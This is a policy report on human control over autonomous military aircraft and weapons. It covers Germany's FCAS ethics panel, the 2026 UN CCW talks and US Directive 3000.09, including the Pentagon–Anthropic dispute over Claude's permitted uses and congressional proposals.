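Germany also tried to bring ethics into the design of military aircraft. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was a plan by Germany, France and Spain for a new crewed fighter and accompanying drones, all connected by a network. In 2019 the aircraft maker Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, started an expert panel on how to use new technology responsibly in FCAS. Its members came from the defence and foreign ministries, foundations, universities and think tanks. Airbus' *Future Combat Air System* (2020) describes the panel as independent and says its task was to define and propose ethical and legal "guard rails". Airbus hoped to build much of the aircraft, so it was helping to organise the discussion of limits on its own product.

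The panel did start early. FCAS was not due to enter service until 2040, and engineers can change a design much more cheaply on paper than after the aircraft has flown. In FCAS Forum's *Ethics of defence*, the panel acknowledged that ethics probably played only a minor part in how the leading military powers developed weapons, but argued that Europe should hold the debate anyway.

The guard rails rested on the idea that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System* lists a radio interview with Wolfgang Koch, the institute's chief scientist, under a title that translates as "Only people can be responsible for something". This principle is demanding for designers, because a person can hardly take responsibility for an attack if the screen shows only a red box and a button marked "approve".

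Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE therefore worked on a demonstrator that shows operators how the AI classified a target and lets them check the result. Suppose the software labels a vehicle in a wood as a missile launcher. If the operator sees only the label, they have to trust it or ignore it. If they can also see which part of the image the software relied on, they may notice that the supposed launch tube is a log on a timber lorry.

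A display that explains the AI's answers would make human approval more than a formality, provided the operator has time to look at it and the link to the drone holds. But a convincing explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer more, so designers would need to test whether operators catch more of the AI's mistakes with the display than without it.

A specification has to contain requirements that a manufacturer can meet or fail, so neither guard rails nor a demonstrator is one. For example, a specification might require a drone to release weapons only at targets an operator has confirmed, and to withdraw if it loses the link beforehand. In October 2021 the SPD's working group was still asking the next government to make "meaningful human control" binding in the development of FCAS and to guarantee it in use, so the party evidently did not think the panel had settled the matter.

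On 8 June 2026 Berlin said that Germany and France had agreed to abandon the joint fighter because Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault could not work together, according to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026). The ethics rules had not delayed the aircraft, and they were never tested in it. The demonstrator remained a research project, and any requirement written specifically for the joint fighter lost its purpose.

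The network is to continue as a European project. A German official called it a "nervous system" connecting aircraft, drones and other components. If, as Bondar and Mande suggest, the choice of target moves from the aircraft to the network, rules on human control may matter most there. The panel's proposals will affect the network only if the governments paying for it make them requirements.

### German combat aircraft in late 2026

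Germany has not yet decided what will replace its Eurofighters. Defence minister Boris Pistorius intends to choose a direction by the end of March 2027 (Linnemann, 2026, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*). One option is to join GCAP, the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan plan to have in service in 2035. The other, a new European project with Spain and perhaps Sweden, would take until the early 2040s. In October, Linnemann (2026, *Schweden oder Briten*) reported that a ministry paper recommends working with Sweden and Spain.

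The choice also affects how much influence Germany would have over human control. The Financial Times reported in November that Italy's defence minister wanted to offer Germany only observer status in GCAP, which would give it no part in the design. The Italian government denied this and described observer status as a first step towards full membership. As an observer, Germany could set rules for how its own pilots use the aircraft but would have little say over what the software can do.

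Germany planned to have its first unmanned jets by 2029 and considered buying about twelve of Boeing's Australian-built MQ-28 Ghost Bats as a stopgap, for more than €800 million. In October 2026 the ministry dropped the direct purchase in favour of a competition. It did so because the aircraft needed extensive changes to attack ground targets and would not have been ready by 2029, and because Berlin wanted more control over sensitive mission software, according to *轉向歐洲自主！德國改「競爭優先」路線 要MQ-28幽靈蝙蝠「入列排隊」* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of reports by Politico and Breaking Defense.

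That meant national control, so that Germany would not depend on a foreign supplier, rather than human control over each attack. But the two are connected, because a government that cannot change an aircraft's software cannot build in its own limits.

Militarnyi's *Germany Abandoned Plans to Directly Purchase MQ-28 Ghost Bat Uncrewed Fighter Jets* (2026) forecasts tests from 2027 and service perhaps only in the early 2030s. The MQ-28 can still compete. Its rivals include the U740 Valkyrie, from Airbus and the American company Kratos, which first flew in Europe in October, and the CA-1 Europa, an AI-controlled ground-attack jet from the German company Helsing. The CA-1 has yet to fly, but n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026) reports that Helsing's AI repeatedly beat human pilots in simulated air combat. Those results concern flying and tactics and do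 not show who will approve the CA-1's attacks.

The Eurodrone, which is due to replace the Heron TP, is not yet available and will cost Germany about €800 million more than planned, according to hartpunkt's *MALE RPAS* (2026). Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the Bundestag's budget committee approved more spending on Heron TP weapons on 4 November.

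Germany has bought loitering munitions from three manufacturers for billions of euros, with deliveries due to begin soon, according to Abendzeitung's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* (2026). In Ukraine, drones of this kind have come closest to choosing their own targets, so the SPD's fear of automation applies more to them than to the Heron TP. Yet when the Bundestag approved the purchase, the criticism Trams highlighted in *Kamikaze-Drohnen für die Bundeswehr* concerned one of the companies involved. Since Russia's invasion, German politicians seem to have become much less willing to delay a drone on ethical grounds.

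## The UN talks on autonomous weapons, and public opinion

While German politicians argued about the Heron TP, their government said it wanted an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The main talks on such a ban take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. In November 2026 its members agreed to spend two more years writing rules for autonomous weapons and put off deciding whether the rules would be binding.

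### Thirteen years of talks

The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings in each of the next three years and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Decisions need consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 members can block them.

The consensus rule keeps the major military powers in the talks, because nobody can outvote them. Members can still agree on bans under this rule, as they did in 1995 when they banned lasers designed to blind people before such weapons had spread. But few generals thought they needed a blinding laser, whereas jamming gives armies a strong reason to want drones that can attack without a radio link.

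In 2023 the members told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of a possible treaty without agreeing that there should be one. That October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, urged world leaders to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026. Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported the appeal.

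Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions are not binding. Few states have opposed the resolutions on autonomous weapons there. Austria and 43 other states proposed the first in 2023, and 164 states supported it, according to the ICRC (2024). A second passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. In November 2025, 156 states supported a third in committee, but the United States, which had voted for the first, joined Russia in opposing it.

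In Geneva, the expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, turned governments' proposals into a "rolling text", which he revised after each round. The group had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years. The convention's annual meeting in 2025, planned for three days, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. By then 42 states had declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number had passed 70 by September 2026.

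### The expert group's report of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system, confirms that the laws of war apply to such systems, and states that using them lawfully requires control and human judgement. It also lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. It is not binding, but it is the first detailed text on these weapons that the United States, Russia and China have all accepted.

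The definition covers weapons and other components operating together that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and killing people without intervention by a human operator. The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Without that phrase, the definition could include a whole network in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere checks it and an aircraft attacks it. This deals fairly well with the worry that people will examine the drone but overlook the software that chose its target. But Sari notes that a literal reading might also make any sensor that could feed such a network part of a weapon.

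Because the definition uses the word "capable," a jet whose software could attack by itself would seem to meet it even if the jet's orders always required a pilot's approval.

Several governments were unhappy with what the group left out. Austria's delegate complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The Washington Post later reported that American and Russian diplomats were responsible. They forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a summary of the Post's report, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) adds that they deleted a demand for "predictable and reliable"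 weapons during the last 15 hours. The Post relied on anonymous sources, but Austria's public complaint makes its account more credible.

The American delegate gave a milder explanation, that the group had run out of time on some subjects, including when to review modified weapons. France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the final report. Lack of time cannot fully explain the omission, because a draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already asked states to review any modification that significantly changed how a weapon selects or attacks targets. The omission is serious for unmanned aircraft, whose category can change with their software.

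### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

Most treaty proposals would ban the worst systems and limit all the others. Guterres would ban lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and would regulate the rest, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026).

Governments can agree on this structure and still disagree about nearly everything in it, because its effect depends on what the ban covers. The December draft would ban autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with the laws of war for some other reason. Those laws already forbid using such weapons, so the ban would mostly restate existing duties, though it might make them harder to ignore.

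The Red Cross wants a broader ban. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the Red Cross and the UN would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and autonomous weapons that deliberately target people. The ban on targeting people would be a new rule, since soldiers are normally lawful targets. It follows from the view that a machine, however accurate, should not decide to kill a person.

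China proposed a much narrower ban in a 2022 working paper. It described an "unacceptable" weapon as one that, among other things, has no human control at any stage, cannot be stopped once activated, and can learn and expand its own abilities in unexpected ways. Hardly any air force would want such a jet, so China could support this ban without giving up any aircraft it is likely to build.

### Applying the draft limits to a combat jet

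The December draft sets out the limits in detail. The experts changed it before September, so it shows what governments were considering rather than what they accepted.

Suppose an air force sends an unmanned jet with four missiles to hunt for mobile missile launchers behind enemy lines, where jamming cuts the radio link. The commander allows it to search an area of 50 by 50 kilometres for two hours.

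| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What the commander might set | Would it restrict the jet? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | One model of launcher | Yes, it must ignore other vehicles |
| Limit the duration | Two hours | Barely, since fuel limits it anyway |
| Limit the area | 50 by 50 kilometres | Somewhat, since it cannot chase a launcher across the boundary |
| Limit the number of attacks | Four | Only if the limit is below the number of missiles |
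| Stop the system from significantly changing its mission without a person | No new target types, no larger area | Yes, especially if the software learns in flight |
| Allow timely deactivation, or have the weapon disable itself | Weapons switch off after two hours | Barely, because a timer is enough |
| Attack only military objects | Launchers | Not on this mission |

The jet could carry out a fully autonomous attack within all of these limits. The draft sets no maximum for the duration, the area or the number of attacks, so each government would choose its own. It also introduces these measures with "should" rather than "must". The "and/or" in the deactivation provision lets a designer install only a mechanism that disables the weapon automatically, so nobody needs to be able to call the jet back.

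The limits on target types and on changing the mission would restrict the jet most. They would stop it from choosing a fuel lorry as a substitute target when it found no launchers. But a cautious commander would probably impose both limits anyway, because an aircraft that chooses new targets itself is also a danger to its own side.

A separate prohibition in the draft might matter more. It forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. The commander knows what a missile does to a launcher but not where the launchers will be or who will be near them. That uncertainty may be acceptable in an empty desert, but it may not be in an area with villages.

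The jet must also identify each launcher correctly. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* says attackers have a duty to verify the particular object they attack. Deciding that launchers are lawful targets does not establish that a shape on the sensor is a launcher. Sari (2026) concludes that nobody can fully fulfil this duty when activating the weapon. If only a person may complete the check, the jet cannot lawfully attack once it loses its link. If software may complete part of it, the attack could be lawful, provided the software is good enough. The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is compatible with either rule.

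Unlike the measures in the table, the requirement that the United States and Russia reportedly removed could have ruled out full autonomy in the jet. If it meant that a person had to review every target before the attack, it would have kept a human in the loop.

Even the stricter rules the Red Cross wants would allow some autonomous jets. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning systems designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as a tank, rather than a bridge or house that an army is using. A jet could therefore attack launchers, radars or bombers, but it could not select a bridge as a target. Horowitz's imagined aircraft that attacks enemy bombers would probably be allowed, although the bombers have crews. The ban on targeting people would mainly affect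 small drones that hunt soldiers.

### What governments asked for

At the preparatory meeting in September, the Russian delegate said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. A government with these views has little to gain from a treaty, and Russia was already using drones like the V2U.

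In her statement, the American delegate asked for more work on how existing law applies, several more years of talks, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about what each country does. She did not reject a treaty outright. Her proposals would be useful, but none would commit the United States to a new limit. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that at the November conference the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate prohibitions.

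China made one of the shortest statements. It supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, which left it free to back almost any outcome.

The states seeking a treaty argued that discussion had gone on long enough. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 states that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations". A year later Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. The Red Cross agreed, and wanted negotiations in 2027. India wanted the group to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. France would have accepted a mandate to negotiate but was willing to settle for less.

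### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what followed. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but he describes specifically how the text changed.

Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed on. On Friday, the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were considering whether to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions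 and restrictions had been removed.

The final decision gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. States will decide only after that whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the decision a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

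The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, since the group must now write an instrument rather than a set of elements for one. But Russia and the United States can still veto the content, and later the legal form. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one, though under the consensus rule that was not enough. Formal negotiations had not begun on the treaty that Guterres and Spoljaric wanted by 2026.

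### What surveys show about the public and the armed forces

In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos asked about 19,000 adults in 28 countries how they felt about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Sixty-one percent were opposed and 21 percent were in favour. Of those opposed, 66 percent objected that machines should not be allowed to kill. The Stop Killer Robots campaign commissioned the poll, but the question was worded quite fairly in explaining how these weapons differ from remotely piloted drones. Majorities in the United States, Russia and China were opposed, but their governments still resisted or avoided a strict treaty.

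Public support for military AI rises when people are told that rivals are developing it. In August 2018 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, asked 2,000 US internet users whether their country should develop AI for warfare. Thirty percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed. When the question added that adversaries were already developing it, 45 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed. "AI for warfare" is much broader than autonomous attack, so these figures are only a rough guide to opinion on autonomous weapons. But Horowitz found a similar effect in 2016, in experiments that asked Americans specifically about such weapons. Support rose when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and when the weapons would protect American troops. Opposition is therefore likely to weaken when a government would most want these weapons.

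In surveys, members of the armed forces have been more cautious than enthusiastic about drones and AI weapons. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. These troops preferred crewed aircraft to remotely piloted drones, especially when friendly troops were close to the enemy. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at two American war colleges and found that their trust in AI weapons depended on how commanders would use the weapons and how closely people would supervise them.

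None of these surveys measures whether opposition delays autonomous weapons. People can oppose the weapons in a poll and never think about them when voting, and the pollsters did not ask what people would give up to avoid them. In Germany, members and leaders of one party caused the delay when the government needed that party's votes. Officers' doubts could have a more direct effect, because officers help decide what an aircraft must do and whether it is ready. But those doubts are mostly about trusting the machine, so successful tests could remove them.

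### Whether the talks have delayed any aircraft

The talks have probably not delayed any military aircraft so far. Israel kept offering the Harpy for sale, and Russia put the V2U into service while its diplomats took part in the expert group. J-UCAS, UCLASS and the Franco-German fighter all ended for reasons unrelated to the talks.

Some delay could have left no public trace, because much of this work is secret and officials may have dropped ideas early in expectation of a ban. The talks have also given politicians language to use at home, such as the SPD's demand for "meaningful human control", though that demand did not slow work on Germany's next fighter.

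A binding rule is very unlikely to take effect before about 2030. The expert group has until the end of 2028 to finish its text, and states would then have to adopt it as a protocol. A protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it would bind only the states that accept it.

Løvold thinks states that want real limits will now have to look outside the CCW. Campaigners against landmines did this, and more than 160 countries have joined the resulting 1997 treaty banning them, but the United States, Russia and China never did. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might restrain smaller air forces and perhaps discourage companies that sell to them, but it would leave the countries with the most advanced unmanned jets to set their own rules.

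## The US rules on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

A treaty is very unlikely to take effect before about 2030, so for now each country sets its own rules for autonomous weapons. The United States was the first to publish a detailed policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The Pentagon renewed it in 2017 and revised it in January 2023. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. The 2023 version is therefore the latest whose contents are known.

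### Two reviews, three signatures each

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through testing and a legal review. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (making the weapon available for real operations).

Before development, the three officials are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers and testing specialists supports them and advises programme managers on whether they need a review.

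Formal development starts only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design. Horowitz stresses that the directive does not regulate the earlier research, prototypes and experiments.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, such as the Navy's Phalanx gun;
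- operator-supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as disabling a drone's electronics.

The last three exemptions apply only to attacks on "materiel", which means equipment rather than people.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The testing rules and the duty to carry out a legal review still apply, because they also appear in parts of the directive that the waiver does not cover. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to Congress, with the reason and the expected duration.

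### A launcher-hunting jet goes through the process

Suppose the US Air Force develops an unmanned jet to find and destroy mobile missile launchers. At first a pilot chooses the targets, but later the Air Force wants the jet to choose them itself.

| Stage | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype finds and attacks dummy launchers by itself on a test range | No | Formal development has not started |
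| The first service version attacks only launchers a pilot has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The jet gains a mode that shoots down missiles fired at it while an operator watches | No | It is defending an unmanned aircraft against equipment |
| An update lets it attack any launcher of one model within a set area | Yes, twice | It has become an autonomous weapon system |
| A later update adds bridges to its targets | Yes, twice more, if the change is substantial | The earlier approval covered only launchers |
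| War breaks out before the officials have finished | Not if the deputy secretary grants a waiver | Urgent military need |

The exemption for defensive use also seems to cover a supervised unmanned jet that shoots at a fighter attacking it, because an enemy fighter is equipment even with a pilot inside. Such a jet could therefore engage in limited autonomous air combat without the senior officials reviewing it.

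The update that lets the jet choose which launchers to attack must go through the full procedure. Before development, the officials must verify that the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, that the way the jet selects targets accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target, that a preliminary legal review is complete, and that a test plan exists.

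They must then verify that the jet will break off or request an operator's input if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. For example, if the commander has set an area of 50 by 50 kilometres and a launcher drives out of it during the attack, the jet must get an operator's approval to continue. If jamming has cut the radio link, the jet must break off. But the Pentagon set no maximum for the time or the area, so another commander could permit a search of a whole province for as long as the fuel lasts.

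The rules also do not always require that an operator be able to call the jet back. An operator-supervised weapon must by definition let a person intervene, but other autonomous weapons need not. The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Horowitz evidently does not think this requires a working link at all times, since he accepts a missile that nobody can overrule after launch. A jet that reliably breaks off by itself could presumably meet these requirements too.

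Testing is probably the hardest part. Testers must try the jet in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the targets are launchers, that would mean decoys, netting and lorries of a similar shape. Testers also look for unexpected behaviour and try to hack the software. Before the jet is fielded, they must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct faults that appear in service. After each later software change, they must check that it has not weakened critical safety features.

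The directive sets no pass mark for any of this. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, and its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". If the jet mistook one fuel lorry in a hundred for a launcher, the officials would have to decide for themselves whether that was acceptable.

### Nothing banned, and no human in the loop required

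An autonomous jet that passed these checks would comply with US policy even if no person approved any of its attacks. The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, including those that target people. Horowitz thinks weapons that target people would have much more trouble passing the checks, because it is far harder to show that software can tell whether a person is a lawful target than to show that it can recognise a ship or an aircraft. His judgement is based on the technology of 2025, and this obstacle will shrink as the software improves.

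In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement. Horowitz had written a year earlier that his office had intentionally left out the phrase "in the loop", and that senior leaders kept citing a requirement that did not exist.

He also offers an explanation that makes the official's claim easier to defend. "In the loop" can mean that a person approves each attack or, more broadly, that a person authorises the mission and answers for it. In the broader sense, somebody is always in the loop, even when the jet attacks launchers that nobody has selected. The official may have meant this, since the same statement referred to "critical operational decisions". But most listeners will take the phrase to mean approval of each attack, and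 in that sense the claim is false, as the Phalanx's automatic mode shows.

The United States does have a human-in-the-loop policy for nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

### Human Rights Watch's criticism and Horowitz's reply

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 revision an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, mainly because it contained no prohibition. It also complained that the Pentagon still had not explained what an "appropriate level" of human judgment was or who would determine it, that officials could waive the reviews, and that outsiders could not tell how the process worked.

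Some of its criticisms were about changes in wording. The 2012 version was meant to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the new one refers six times to "sufficient confidence". The Pentagon had also removed several uses of the word "control", including a reference to losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. An official explained in a briefing that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment".

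These points vary in strength. Removing "control" from that passage matters less than it seems, because the 2023 text still requires protection against unauthorised people interfering with a weapon. The new definition of "unintended engagement" is narrower, but it expressly includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so Human Rights Watch's fear that it would leave out damage to civilian infrastructure was probably exaggerated.

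Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2022 that the "fundamental approach" of the original directive was sound. His 2025 essay addresses two of the main criticisms, on prohibitions and on human judgment, though it is not a direct reply to Human Rights Watch. He points out that although the directive bans nothing, a weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail its legal review, as any other weapon would.

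The legal review only partly substitutes for a ban. Reviewers can reject a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but they cannot reject one on the grounds that a machine should not decide to kill a person, because no law yet prohibits that. Human Rights Watch wants a ban for that reason. Horowitz's standard for human judgment, an informed decision by an accountable person, is reasonable, but it appears in his essay and not in the directive. The three officials could adopt a weaker standard, and the public might never find out.

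### Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

In early 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude the armed forces already used, tried to set a stricter limit than the Pentagon's own. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

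Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and did not call them wrong in principle. His argument corresponds to the philosophical objection that machines cannot yet judge whom to attack, an objection that better software could remove.

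Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. They objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could lawfully do, and argued that a commander should not have to depend on a supplier's permission during an operation.

The two sides were therefore arguing less about whether to build such a weapon now than about who should decide. Directive 3000.09 could not settle this, because it bans nothing. If the three senior officials approved a fully autonomous jet and its legal review was favourable, using Claude in it would be a lawful use. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions "ultimately drive outcomes", which is a reason to allow developers some say. A reason to leave the decision to the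 government is that voters can remove it, which they cannot do to a company's board.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the armed forces to sabotage. Anthropic sued. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether autonomous weapons are acceptable.

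Even after the refusal, the US military reportedly used Claude to help orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, according to NOTUS. The campaign began the day after Trump's order. Helping people find targets was not one of the two uses Anthropic had refused. No aircraft was known to need Claude, so the dispute probably delayed none.

### The order to rewrite the directive

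The government gave its longer-term answer on 5 June 2026 in a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the new policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but a supplier's terms would clearly conflict with the policy if they reserved the right to block some military uses.

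The same memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. It gives little indication of what should change. It criticises earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to AI, which points towards faster approval. But it also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed".

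That definition could be stricter than the 2023 directive. If the Pentagon applied it literally to weapons, a jet that nobody could contact in jammed airspace would have trouble meeting it. But if "as needed" allows the jet to correct itself by breaking off, little would change.

On 12 June Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions about the rewrite and asked for answers within two weeks. Gallego (2026) asked how the new rules would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and who would deal with harm to civilians. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the country would expel American forces from its bases. With the launcher-hunting jet, an enemy might do this by parking a decoy beside a village. When NOTUS interviewed Gallego the following week, he had not received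 an answer.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No public text of a revised directive appears to exist, and it is unclear whether Hegseth has issued one. Some of the new policy may be secret, because the memorandum called for a classified annex. So nobody outside the government can say whether the three officials still have to sign, whether the exemptions are wider, or whether the policy still includes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

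### What Congress has proposed

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority accepted text based largely on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so it was not trying to stop autonomous weapons.

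The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added specific requirements. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its operation. The weapon would need a fail-safe that enabled manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses.

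These requirements could restrict an unmanned jet more than anything in the 2023 directive. Manual control needs a radio link, so a strict reading would rule out attacks by a jet whose link the enemy has jammed. A looser reading would require only that the jet have manual controls, even if they don't work over enemy territory. Under either reading, recording how the jet chose its targets, as Heyns had suggested, would help investigators find out why it had attacked the wrong lorry.

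The requirements also need people to enforce them. The committee assigned the Pentagon's office for operational testing to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Tsotniashvili, another expert quoted in Small Wars Journal, said that putting the directive into law was necessary but insufficient, and warned that human oversight could become "ceremonial".

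The House Armed Services Committee focused on a different gap, mission planning. Its version would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to cover it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would help address Bondar and Mande's worry about software outside the aircraft choosing targets.

Horowitz is relaxed about changes to the directive because he expects the armed forces to want reliable weapons. But he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law on the human role in decisions about force. Congress had not settled the matter by late October, when the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging it to include safeguards in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

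### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the revised directive remained unpublished, the Pentagon announced plans to use many more unmanned weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start work on 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the armed forces' twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs operations across the services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June.

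Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon intends to discuss the command's powers with Congress before the end of December and to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) notes that a new combatant command needs legislation. But according to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

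Despite its name, the command deals mainly with unmanned weapons in general. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers, and many of those forces could be remotely piloted or semi-autonomous. The mission statement does not mention choosing targets or human control.

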